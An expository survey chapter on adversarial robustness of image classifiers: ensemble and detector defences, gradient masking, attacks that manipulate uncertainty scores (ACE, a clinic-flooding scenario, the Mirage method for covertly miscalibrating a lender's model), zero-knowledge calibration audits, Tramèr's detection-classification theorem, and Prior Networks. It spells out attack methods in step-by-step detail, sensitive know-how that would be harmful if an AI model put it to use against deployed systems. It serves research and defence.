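Researchers also hoped that several weak detectors together would catch attacks that individual ones missed. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this with three detectors on CIFAR-10, flagging an image if any of the three detected an attack. Two were neural networks trained to recognize attacks. Gong and colleagues' network took the image as input, while Metzen and colleagues' took the classifier's internal features. The third detector was Feinman and colleagues' density estimate.

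An attacker needed an average distortion of 0.11 to fool the classifier alone and 0.18 to fool it and all three detectors. The larger distortion was still imperceptible. The next table shows how often an attack built to evade one detector also evaded another, which may explain why combining the detectors helped so little.

| Attack built to evade | Also evaded Gong | Also evaded Metzen | Also evaded Feinman |
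|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

The density estimate added almost nothing, since nearly every attack that evaded either of the other detectors evaded it too.

He and colleagues also attacked an ensemble whose members were meant to disagree under attack. For MNIST, it had one network that classified all ten digits and 20 specialists that each classified only some of them. For every image tested, the adaptive attack fooled the main network and all the relevant specialists together, which the design was meant to prevent. The ensemble's confidence in the wrong answers was higher than its average confidence on clean images. The attack needed only 6% more distortion than an equally confident attack on a single network.

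Distortion figures like these depend on how good the search was, so they can make a defence look better than it is. Another detector, tested by He and colleagues, compares predictions on the original image, a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours. On CIFAR-10, evading the whole detector took an average distortion of 0.60, while fooling the classifier on the copy with fewer colours took 0.95. Evading the whole detector should take at least as much distortion as fooling the classifier on one copy, so the search against that copy had probably missed smaller changes.

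### Training an ensemble to disagree

If attacks transfer because networks share weaknesses, a developer could train the networks to have different weaknesses. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of doing this, all combined with adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of them, with a budget of 8. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients.

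| Method | How it makes the networks differ | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Varies the probabilities of the less likely classes | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| GAL | Makes the networks' gradients point in different directions | 79.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% |
| TRS | Separates the gradients and smooths the networks | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | Gives each network different fragile features | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
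| CEAT | Trains each network harder on images that divide the others | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

Mądry and colleagues' single network, defended only by adversarial training, was 45.8% accurate against a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget. Three of these five ensembles did about as well or worse. The comparison is rough because the network designs differ, but it suggests that adversarial training accounts for much of the robustness. On CIFAR-100, the seven methods' accuracy against AutoAttack ranged from 15.8% to 27.7%.

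Making each network more robust can also reduce the variety in an ensemble. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) limits how fast each network's output can change as its input changes. This made each network harder to fool but also made the networks more alike, so more attacks transferred between them. A training method called LOTOS reduced the transfer and made ensembles more robust to black-box attacks, but these are a weaker test than an adaptive attack on the whole ensemble.

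Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, trained each network in an ensemble to split the classes into groups in a different way, then combined the networks' answers to identify the class. This ensemble resisted adaptive attacks better than an ordinary one, and adversarial training improved its resistance further. They note that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

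### The multi-resolution self-ensemble

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) described an ensemble defence that seemed to match the best adversarially trained networks without adversarial training. Its reported accuracy under AutoAttack was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

Their network receives several copies of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It combines predictions from many of its layers. This was meant to help it resist attacks, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a picture of a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still classifying it as a dog.

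They also replaced the usual average with a rule called CrossMax. Suppose nine predictors favour "dog" over "car" by 2 logits each, and an attacker makes the tenth favour "car" by 30. The average favours "car" by 1.2, so fooling one predictor is enough. The median would still favour "dog" by 2. CrossMax first adjusts the logits so that no predictor or class can dominate, then takes the median or a value near the top for each class. Averaging probabilities instead of logits, as in the standard deep-ensemble recipe, also limits the damage, because one predictor in ten can't shift the average by more than 0.1.

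In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, mostly caused by the random changes to the input. To test the original attack, they retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the images, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

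They then built a stronger attack from existing techniques. The table shows the accuracy that remained at each stage.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD aimed at a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

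These figures come from 100 test images, so an accuracy of 11% has a standard error of about 3 points, which is far too small to explain the difference from the original result.

The first version of the attackers' report put accuracy near zero, but their attack also contained a mistake. Each round limited how far a pixel could change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so after 20 rounds a pixel could have changed by 160 instead of 8. Fort found the error, the attackers acknowledged it, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

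Fort (2025) replied in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reporting a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the model. The corrected 14% is for the version with public code, so the two results don't conflict, and both are less than half of the original 48%.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture, the audience saw an attacked picture of a house and one of the sea, with a short list of possible classes. Most people chose "road" and "mountain", matching the model's answers. If a change within the budget alters what people see, the model's new answer isn't a mistake. But these were two selected images, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful attacks looked like the new class.

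### A checklist for judging a claimed detector

1. Look for a claim that someone could prove wrong. It should state the dataset, the perturbation budget, what the attacker knows and the share of attacks that get through.
2. Check that the researchers designed an attack after fixing the final version of the detector, and that the attack targets the label and the score together. If the first attempt fails, they should find out why and try another.
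3. If the model uses randomness, the attack should average over it. The researchers should increase the number of samples until the result stops changing. For the self-ensemble, this took about 100.
4. Look for the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. One-step attacks shouldn't beat attacks with many steps, black-box attacks shouldn't beat white-box ones, and random changes shouldn't find errors that a gradient search misses. A larger budget should help the attacker, and an unlimited one should let every attack succeed. Carbone and colleagues' HMC results on MNIST showed one of these signs, since random changes did more damage than PGD.
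5. Ask whether the attack can find adversarial examples that the researchers know are there, as in the test with the retrained last layer.
6. Check the code for a double softmax, gradients of zero and layers that use averages from the test batch. A separate program should load the finished images, measure the changes from the originals and run the detector again.
7. Ask for the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or lower, for each attack. Carlini and Wagner recommend this because overall accuracy can hide a useless detector.
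8. Count an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it. If one attack fools the model on 60 images out of 100 and another on 50, including 30 that the first one missed, accuracy is 10%, not 40%.
9. Don't rely on MNIST alone, and compare the detector with an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one under the same budget.
10. Prefer detectors with public code and trained weights. Feng and colleagues could find the errors in the Bayesian studies only because the code was available, and Fort found the error in the attack on the self-ensemble by reading the attackers' code.

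## Attacks on the uncertainty score itself

An attacker can do harm without changing any of a model's predictions. If people use an uncertainty score to decide which predictions to trust, changing the score may be enough. The attacker might want to:

- make correct answers look doubtful, so that people waste time checking them or the system refuses a service
- make wrong answers look sure, so that nobody checks them
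- make unfamiliar inputs look familiar, so that the model answers when it should have declined

Changing the uncertainty score usually takes a smaller perturbation than changing the label. To change the label, the attacker has to push the input over the boundary between two classes, but even a small move towards the boundary lowers the model's confidence. Monitoring accuracy won't reveal an attack that changes only the score, because the predictions stay the same.

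### Reversing the ranking of right and wrong answers

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, combined the first two aims in an attack called ACE:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence in its predicted class with respect to the pixels, and keep only the signs, as FGSM does.
2. If the prediction is correct, change every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers confidence. If it is wrong, change every pixel in the direction that raises confidence.
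3. If this alters the predicted class, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If no attempt works, leave the image alone.

In one example, a network correctly labelled a picture of a tank but mistook a pair of binoculars for a tank. After the attack, it was more confident about the binoculars than about the real tank.

The table shows selective risk averaged over all coverage levels (AURC) for ImageNet classifiers under white-box attack. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

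| Model and score | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, top probability | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Five ResNet-50s, averaged top probability | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| Ten ResNet-50s, averaged top probability | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |
| MobileNetV2, top probability | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% |
| MobileNetV2, predictive entropy over 30 dropout runs | 9.5% | 34.3% | 62.3% |

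Random scores would give the single ResNet-50 an AURC of 24.0%, equal to its overall error rate r. The worst possible scores would rank every error as more certain than every correct answer. Selective risk would then be 1 up to a coverage of r, and r/c at any higher coverage c. Averaging over all coverages gives an AURC of r(1 − ln r), or 58.2%. The attack came close to that limit with ε = 0.005.

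The dropout results come from an attack that targeted the top probability of a single run with dropout off. With ε = 0.005, this attack did more damage than attacking the entropy directly, which gave an AURC of 58.8%.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide when to abstain. One version, trained on CIFAR-10, had a selective risk of 0.67% at 77.8% coverage. The attack raised the risk to 8.29% at the same coverage. The network's overall error rate was 6.46%, so the risk at this coverage would be 8.30% if every error were among the cases it answered. The attack therefore moved practically all the errors into that group.

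The smaller budget in the table is about an eighth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so rounding would erase the change if the attacker had to upload an image file. A budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 steps. ACE also requires the true label of each image, although an attacker with another accurate model could guess most of them. Some attackers wouldn't need labels. For example, someone who wanted to bankrupt a lender could raise its model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

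The attack doesn't require white-box access either. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the gradients on ten other networks and used only the predicted labels from the target, EfficientNetB0. With a budget of 0.05, the attack raised the target's AURC from 6.9% to 30.1%.

### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks that only lower the uncertainty score. The most effective one raised the probability of the class the model already favoured, so it needed no labels. It used 150 steps of PGD, averaged over 30 sampled models when attacking dropout, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

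They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, then mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100 and attacked only the unfamiliar images. Without an attack, the models tended to decline the unfamiliar images first. As the attack budget grew, this tendency weakened until the models declined the familiar images first. Feng and colleagues also attacked Bayesian networks' detection of unfamiliar inputs.

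Ledda and colleagues rated ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles resisted attack better than single networks and that larger ensembles did better still. The perturbation sizes they allowed may explain much of the difference. In Galil and El-Yaniv's results, an ensemble of five networks had a large advantage over a single network at ε = 0.0005 but very little at 0.005, and Ledda and colleagues tested values up to about 0.03. Ledda and colleagues also based their rating partly on attacked ensembles having lower variance than attacked dropout networks, which doesn't by itself show that the ensembles ranked inputs worse.

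Adversarial training helps to some extent. Galil and El-Yaniv saw no significant benefit in the one adversarially trained network they tested, although its AURC at ε = 0.0005 was 14.5%, half that of the ordinary version. This advantage was gone at ε = 0.005. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) studied 23 models trained to resist attacks and tested six on CIFAR-10 images mixed with images from unseen CIFAR-100 classes. Attacks with a budget of 8/255 lowered the AUC for detecting the unseen classes from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five models, and from 0.84 to 0.35, much worse than guessing, for the sixth.

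Their explanation is that adversarial training makes models less confident to begin with. Suppose there are two classes, the true probability of one is z, and an attacker can shift the model's probability by β. In their analysis, adversarial training then leads the model to predict

z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the model predicts 0.74, so an attacker has to move the prediction further to make the model look certain. With two classes, uncertainty is highest at the boundary between them, so making the label harder to change also limits how far an attacker can raise the uncertainty.

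### Steering the whole prediction

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker choose a complete set of target probabilities π. The attack then searches within the budget for the input x′ that minimizes

−Σₖ πₖ log p̄ₖ(x′)

where p̄ is the model's averaged prediction. Equal target probabilities make the model look unsure, and a target with all the probability on one class makes it look certain.

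They attacked a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST digits, using pictures of the letters A to J as unfamiliar inputs. They limited the distortion, measured as in Carlini and Wagner's tests. With a limit of 0.5, the attack raised the entropy of digits so much that the score was nearly useless for telling them from letters. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, but with the same limit the attack still almost removed the difference between letters and digits.

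One likely reason is that the averaged prediction is uncertain if the sampled networks are individually unsure or if they disagree, but confident only if nearly all of them confidently choose the same class. The network had two hidden layers of ten units, so the effects may differ in size in larger models.

The method also works on numerical predictions. In one example, a winery slightly falsifies the chemical measurements it sends to a rating agency. The changes raise the predicted probability that a wine's quality is above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9, while making the prediction less certain.

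Attacks can't always manipulate the uncertainty score. In a linear regression with about 700 training examples and uncorrelated inputs, almost all the uncertainty came from a constant level of noise, and the attack couldn't increase the total. With only ten training examples, the attack increased uncertainty by moving inputs away from the training data.

### Flooding a clinic with referrals

An attacker who raises every uncertainty score doesn't need to know which predictions are correct. Ledda and colleagues describe how such an attack could overload a hospital with unnecessary further analysis.

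Suppose a clinic's model classifies 1,000 images a day and gets 30 wrong. The staff can review 50 images a day, so the clinic sets its threshold to refer the 50 with the highest uncertainty scores. These include 20 of the errors. The model answers the other 950 and gets 10 wrong, a selective risk of 1.1%.

Now someone with access to the clinic's image-transfer software alters 200 images the model would have classified correctly, pushing their uncertainty scores over the threshold. The predicted classes stay the same, but the clinic has 250 referrals.

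| Clinic's response | Answered by the model | Wrong answers | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold | 750 | 10 (1.3%) | 200 |
| Raise the threshold until it refers only 50 | 950 | 30 (3.2%) | 0 |
| Review 50 of the 250 at random and accept the model's answer for the rest | 950 | 26 (2.7%) | 0 |

If the clinic keeps the threshold and the attack lasts five days, 1,000 images will be waiting, which is 20 days' work. A one-day attack leaves 200 images, or four days' work, which the clinic can't clear at its current capacity because ordinary referrals already fill all 50 daily places. With ten extra reviews a day, clearing those 200 images would take 20 days.

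Raising the threshold avoids the queue, but if the altered images have the highest scores, the staff will spend the whole day checking correct answers. The model will answer all 50 cases it was originally unsure about, including the 20 it gets wrong.

An attacker who knew the true labels could cause the same 30 wrong answers by altering only 40 images, lowering the uncertainty scores of the 20 referred errors and raising those of 20 correct answers. The clinic would still have 50 referrals a day and might not notice the attack.

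### When the model's owner is dishonest

A model's owner can also misuse abstention. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that wants to avoid some applicants without openly rejecting them. Its model labels them "uncertain", and the lender sends them through a review so demanding that many give up. Regulators see few rejections, and the model's accuracy looks normal.

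Rabanser and colleagues showed how to train such a model with a method they call Mirage. It uses the ordinary loss outside the targeted group. Inside the group, it pulls the probability of the correct class towards ε + (1 − ε)/C and that of each other class towards (1 − ε)/C, where C is the number of classes and ε is a margin that keeps the correct class most probable. With two classes and ε = 0.2, the targets are 0.6 and 0.4. The prediction stays correct, but a lender that requires a confidence of 0.8 would decline to answer.

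In a test on loan data, the attack targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the attack and 91.8% after, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

A calibration audit can find the problem, because the model is right far more often than its confidence suggests. But the lender may not want to reveal its model, and the auditor can't just trust the scores the lender reports. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The lender first commits to one model, which it can't swap later. The auditor supplies labelled reference cases, and the lender proves that this model produced the reported probabilities and that, in every range of confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy is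 below an agreed limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

On the loan data, the attack raised the average calibration error from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. The targeted applicants made up only 2.2% of cases, so even a 34-point gap, between 94% accuracy and 60% confidence, would have added just 0.7 points. The retraining therefore seems to have disturbed other applicants' scores too, and a more careful attack might raise the average less. It is important to check each range of confidence separately, because the gap between accuracy and confidence was 11 points in the range that the attack targeted.

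The proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case for the loan model, or seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For a ResNet-50 that estimated age from photographs of faces, Rabanser and colleagues gave a time of 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000.

The audit works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group. If a model fails the audit, that doesn't prove dishonesty, since models are often badly calibrated by accident, but it gives the auditor a reason to investigate.

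### Trusting a score that someone could change

People who set a threshold for abstention usually assume that nobody will tamper with the inputs. Before relying on the threshold, a developer should ask who would gain if the model answered or abstained, and whether that person could change the input. A hospital that controls its scanners and network may have little to worry about, but a lender has more reason to worry because applicants supply the data themselves and want a particular answer.

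A proven limit on how far an attack can distort the score would help, but current limits are weak. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) estimate such a limit for each range of confidence in 11 medical-imaging tasks. They add three terms: the gap between confidence and accuracy on clean images, an allowance for the limited number of images, and the attacker's budget multiplied by the steepest confidence slope found at any image. With a clean gap of 5 points, 100 images, a budget of 0.1 and a slope of 2, the limit is 5 + 13.6 + 20 = 38.6 points.

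The limit isn't strictly guaranteed to hold, because confidence may change more steeply a short distance from an image than at the image itself. For familiar data, it held in at least 90% of the ranges but was typically more than 30 points from the actual gap. It held much less often when the data had shifted.

Monitoring can catch some attacks. A sudden rise in referrals would reveal a flood like the one at the clinic, and an unusual pattern of scores might reveal a crude attack. But *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma et al., 2024) includes an attack that gives each input a random target confidence, which does less damage than the paper's other attacks but makes the scores look more natural.

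Labelling a random sample of answered cases doesn't depend on the score, so it can reveal an attack that leaves the number of referrals unchanged. But the sample has to be fairly large. At the clinic, 100 answered images would contain about one error on a normal day and three under attack, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of 1,000, collected over several days, would contain about 11 errors normally and 32 under attack.

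## What a reject option can add to robustness

A model with a reject option can abstain on an attacked input instead of labelling it. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this advantage is limited, even though noticing an attack sounds much easier than recovering the right label. If computing time doesn't matter, a reject option at most doubles the perturbation size that a model can withstand.

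### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr calls a detector robust on an image, at a budget of ε, if it meets two conditions:

- It gives the original image the correct label.
- It gives every altered version within ε either the correct label or no label.

The first condition rules out a model that rejects every input. A classifier without a reject option is robust on an image only if it labels every version within the budget correctly.

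Anyone who has a detector that is robust at ε can build a classifier from it:

1. Run the detector on the image received. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it declines, search the images within ε/2 of the received one for any image that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

This classifier is robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε. Let x be the original image and x̂ the attacked version, at a distance of at most ε/2 from x.

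- If the detector labels x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is well within ε of x.
- If the detector declines x̂, the search can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.
- The search may find some other accepted image x′ first. That image is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x, so x′ is at most ε from x. The detector makes no mistakes in that range, so the label of x′ is also correct.

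Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result is neither valid message, but can correct only one. If one flip turns 000 into 010, the closest valid message is still 000, but two flips could turn 000 into 011, which is closer to 111. In Tramèr's proof, clean images correspond to valid messages and attacked images to garbled ones.

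Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector labels an image only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker changes x to x̂, moving it by up to ε. The image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, and the classifier labels it correctly because it is close to x. If the detector accepts x̂, then x̂ has the same label as the halfway image, so it is also labeled correctly. Tramèr states this result for any measure of distance, but the proof requires a halfway image, which exists under the usual limits on pixel changes.

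In the second construction, the detector rejects every clean image that lies within ε/2 of a differently labelled one, so its accuracy on clean images drops to the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Fourteen published detectors

Suppose a new detector for CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 90% at a budget of 8/255. The theorem implies that the detector can be converted into a slow classifier with a robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255. The best classifier of the time trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. Researchers would have been very sceptical of a classifier that reached 90%, and Tramèr argues that they should be equally sceptical of the detector.

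Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Many of the papers gave only error rates, so Tramèr calculated a minimum robust accuracy by subtracting the false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a distortion of 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached a robust accuracy of 10% at half that distortion.

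Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a better classifier than any that existed, most of them by a wide margin. Miller and colleagues' detector implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy, while the best existing one reached 30%. The margin was small for a few detectors, such as Feinman and colleagues' (43% against 36%) and another on ImageNet (7% against 5%).

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, which an adaptive attacker would improve on. Even adaptive tests could be too weak. Raghuram and colleagues ran adaptive attacks that allowed a distortion of 8.9 on MNIST, which is larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore often replace a 3 with a genuine picture of an 8, and no detector could distinguish it from a clean input.

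### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the proof may be impossible to run. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. The classifier needs to find only one accepted image, so a gradient search might succeed quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to. Efficient detectors could therefore exist for problems that have no efficient classifier.

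Tramèr doubts that this gap explains the published results. More computing power has not so far produced more robust classifiers. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's *training* images, so the difficulty is generalizing to new ones. For one artificial task, researchers have proved that robustness requires more data however much computation is available. Tramèr's construction uses no more training data than the detector did, so a detector that good would already have solved a problem that seems to require more data.

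Doubling the perturbation budget a model can withstand is still useful. The classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 would give a slow detector with 79% at 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists 64.6% at 8/255 for the same project's best classifier trained without extra real images. The reject option could add about 14 percentage points under attack, but the share of clean images answered correctly would fall from 88.5% to 79%.

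### The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

As of April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.7% accuracy on clean images. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which used adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' original method has 44.0% robust accuracy on the same list.

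Three other results are close to the record or above it:

- A model called MeanSparse, which modifies the top model after training, scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an attack adapted to it.
- Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 75.0% under AutoAttack, with 95.8% on clean images. They used a vision transformer, a kind of network that earlier researchers had thought unsuited to small datasets.
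- *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) adds a new final layer to the top RobustBench model and reports 76.4%, against 74.1% for the original in the same test. The layer compares each image with averages computed over the batch it arrives in, so a prediction can depend on the other images. It also disrupts ordinary gradient attacks, so the test used specially designed ones. Other researchers would need to attack it before the figure is comparable with the rest.

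The best classifiers correctly label about three in four CIFAR-10 images under attack. Some of the remaining quarter may be impossible to classify correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues tested people and the language model GPT-4 on the 2,629 test images that their model got wrong under AutoAttack. Average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, and the researchers classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid. Excluding those would raise the model's robust accuracy to 79.5%. A reject option suits such images well because no label is clearly right.

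Robust models also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 of RobustBench's models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. At the leaderboard's budgets for changes to each pixel, the robust models were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published an accuracy for the exact one.

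### Training a network to be unsure under attack

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to label an attacked picture of a cat "cat". If the network can abstain, it could instead learn to have low confidence in every class. The clean picture must still get a confident "cat", so the training target can't jump to equal probabilities at the slightest change to the picture. One solution is to flatten the target gradually as the change grows. With ten classes, a target halfway between certainty and equal probabilities gives "cat" 0.55 and every other class 0.05.

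The most useful attacked images for this kind of training are ones that the network gets confidently wrong, because a threshold would miss them.

Another approach is to have the network output a Dirichlet distribution instead of one set of class probabilities. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities, with one positive parameter αₖ per class. If S is the sum of the parameters, the average probability of class k is αₖ/S, and a larger S means the distribution is more tightly concentrated around the average. The table gives three examples with three classes.

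| Parameters | Average probabilities | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 1, 1) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.110 | 0.008 |
| (100, 100, 100) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.099 | 0.003 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.099 | 0.265 |

In the second row, the network has evidence that the input is ambiguous, while in the third it has no evidence about the input. A Dirichlet network can distinguish these cases in a single run, but an ensemble needs several networks to do so.

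### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, trained such networks on CIFAR-10. The target for CIFAR-10 images was a Dirichlet distribution concentrated on the correct class. The target for CIFAR-100 images, which stood in for all unfamiliar inputs, was the flat distribution in the last row of the table. They trained a second version to give the flat distribution for images attacked with FGSM as well.

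An attack counted as successful only if it changed the label and also got past the detector. For each attack, the detector's threshold was set so that the share of clean images rejected equaled the share of attacks that succeeded. Repeated FGSM and the momentum method succeeded more than 90% of the time against both an ordinary network and dropout sampling. They succeeded up to 80% of the time against the basic Prior Network and at most 15% of the time against the version trained on attacks.

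Those attackers did not know about the detector. Malinin and Gales then tried an adaptive attack designed to swap the Dirichlet parameters of the two most likely classes. A perfect swap would change the label and leave every uncertainty score unchanged. The attack produced the intended label almost every time on the ordinary network, but only 45% and 40% of the time on the two Prior Networks. Malinin and Gales concluded that, with suitable measures of uncertainty, adversarial attacks "are not a great security concern", but they also called for tests with stronger attacks.

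The adaptive attack was more constrained than a real attacker would be. A real attacker only has to keep the uncertainty score below the threshold, not unchanged, and can aim for whichever wrong class is easiest. The search was also limited to 100 steps. An attack free to use any wrong class might have succeeded much more often.

Tramèr's test gives another reason for doubt. At the worst point for the second Prior Network, 15% of attacks succeeded, the detector rejected 15% of clean images, and the classifier's ordinary error rate was 8%. That leaves a robust accuracy of at least 62%. Malinin and Gales tested changes of at least 30, apparently on the 0-to-255 scale, so their result implies a classifier with at least 62% robust accuracy against changes half that size, or 15/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 44% robust accuracy against smaller changes of 13/255.

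A later study, *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), tested several kinds of Dirichlet network with PGD. None resisted attacks designed to change the predicted label, although Prior Networks did slightly better. High certainty was a good sign that a prediction was correct on clean data, but not under attack, even though the attacks weren't designed to change the uncertainty.

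### Can a network learn its own Dirichlet distribution?

Prior Networks get their target distributions from the developer. Other Dirichlet networks, known as evidential networks, learn from labels alone, and there is a theoretical problem with this. A common loss for one image is minus the logarithm of the average probability of the correct label y:

−log(α_y / S)

The loss depends only on the average, so the parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) have the same loss whichever label is correct, and the network can't learn from the labels which one to output. Another part of the training objective has to determine that, usually a penalty that pulls the parameters towards (1, 1, 1) when the evidence is weak. The difference between "ambiguous" and "unknown" then depends as much on the developer's choice of penalty as on the data.

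Other losses have the same problem. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) reports that theorists have found that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for distributions of this kind, so no loss guarantees that a network does best by reporting the true distribution. Sournac and colleagues add that the resulting scores often rank inputs well in practice, which is enough for setting a threshold.

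### Does adversarial training improve abstention?

Most tests of adversarial training measure accuracy and ignore the uncertainty score. Sournac and colleagues built a benchmark that measures both. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying only the training method (seven), the network design (two), the way the training images were varied (four) and the random start (three). They then tested the networks on clean images, images attacked with AutoAttack and images with ordinary corruptions such as blur. Their main measure of abstention was AUGRC, the share of all cases that a network gets wrong without abstaining, averaged over thresholds.

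The six existing methods are variations on adversarial training (AT). TRADES penalizes differences between a network's predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image. IKL-AT does the same with a modified measure of difference, and TRADES-EMFF adds evidence from several sets of features. Weight perturbation makes training harder by also shifting the network's weights in a harmful direction at each step. The paper introduces the seventh method, EV-AT.

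The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for the larger network with basic image variations. To separate ranking from accuracy, the last two columns give the AUC for detecting errors, calculated with Traub and colleagues' formula.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUGRC, attacked | AUC, clean | AUC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| AT, weight perturbation | 85.3% | 53.6% | 11.6% | 0.85 | 0.97 |
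| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 12.8% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| TRADES, weight perturbation | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3% | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 50.4% | 14.0% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7% | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Sournac and colleagues found that several methods raise robust accuracy but rank errors less well, and their AUC results support this. IKL-AT's accuracy on attacked images was 4.6 percentage points higher than that of plain adversarial training, but its AUC was lower on both clean and attacked images. The network with the highest robust accuracy may therefore not be the best choice for a developer who plans to use a threshold.

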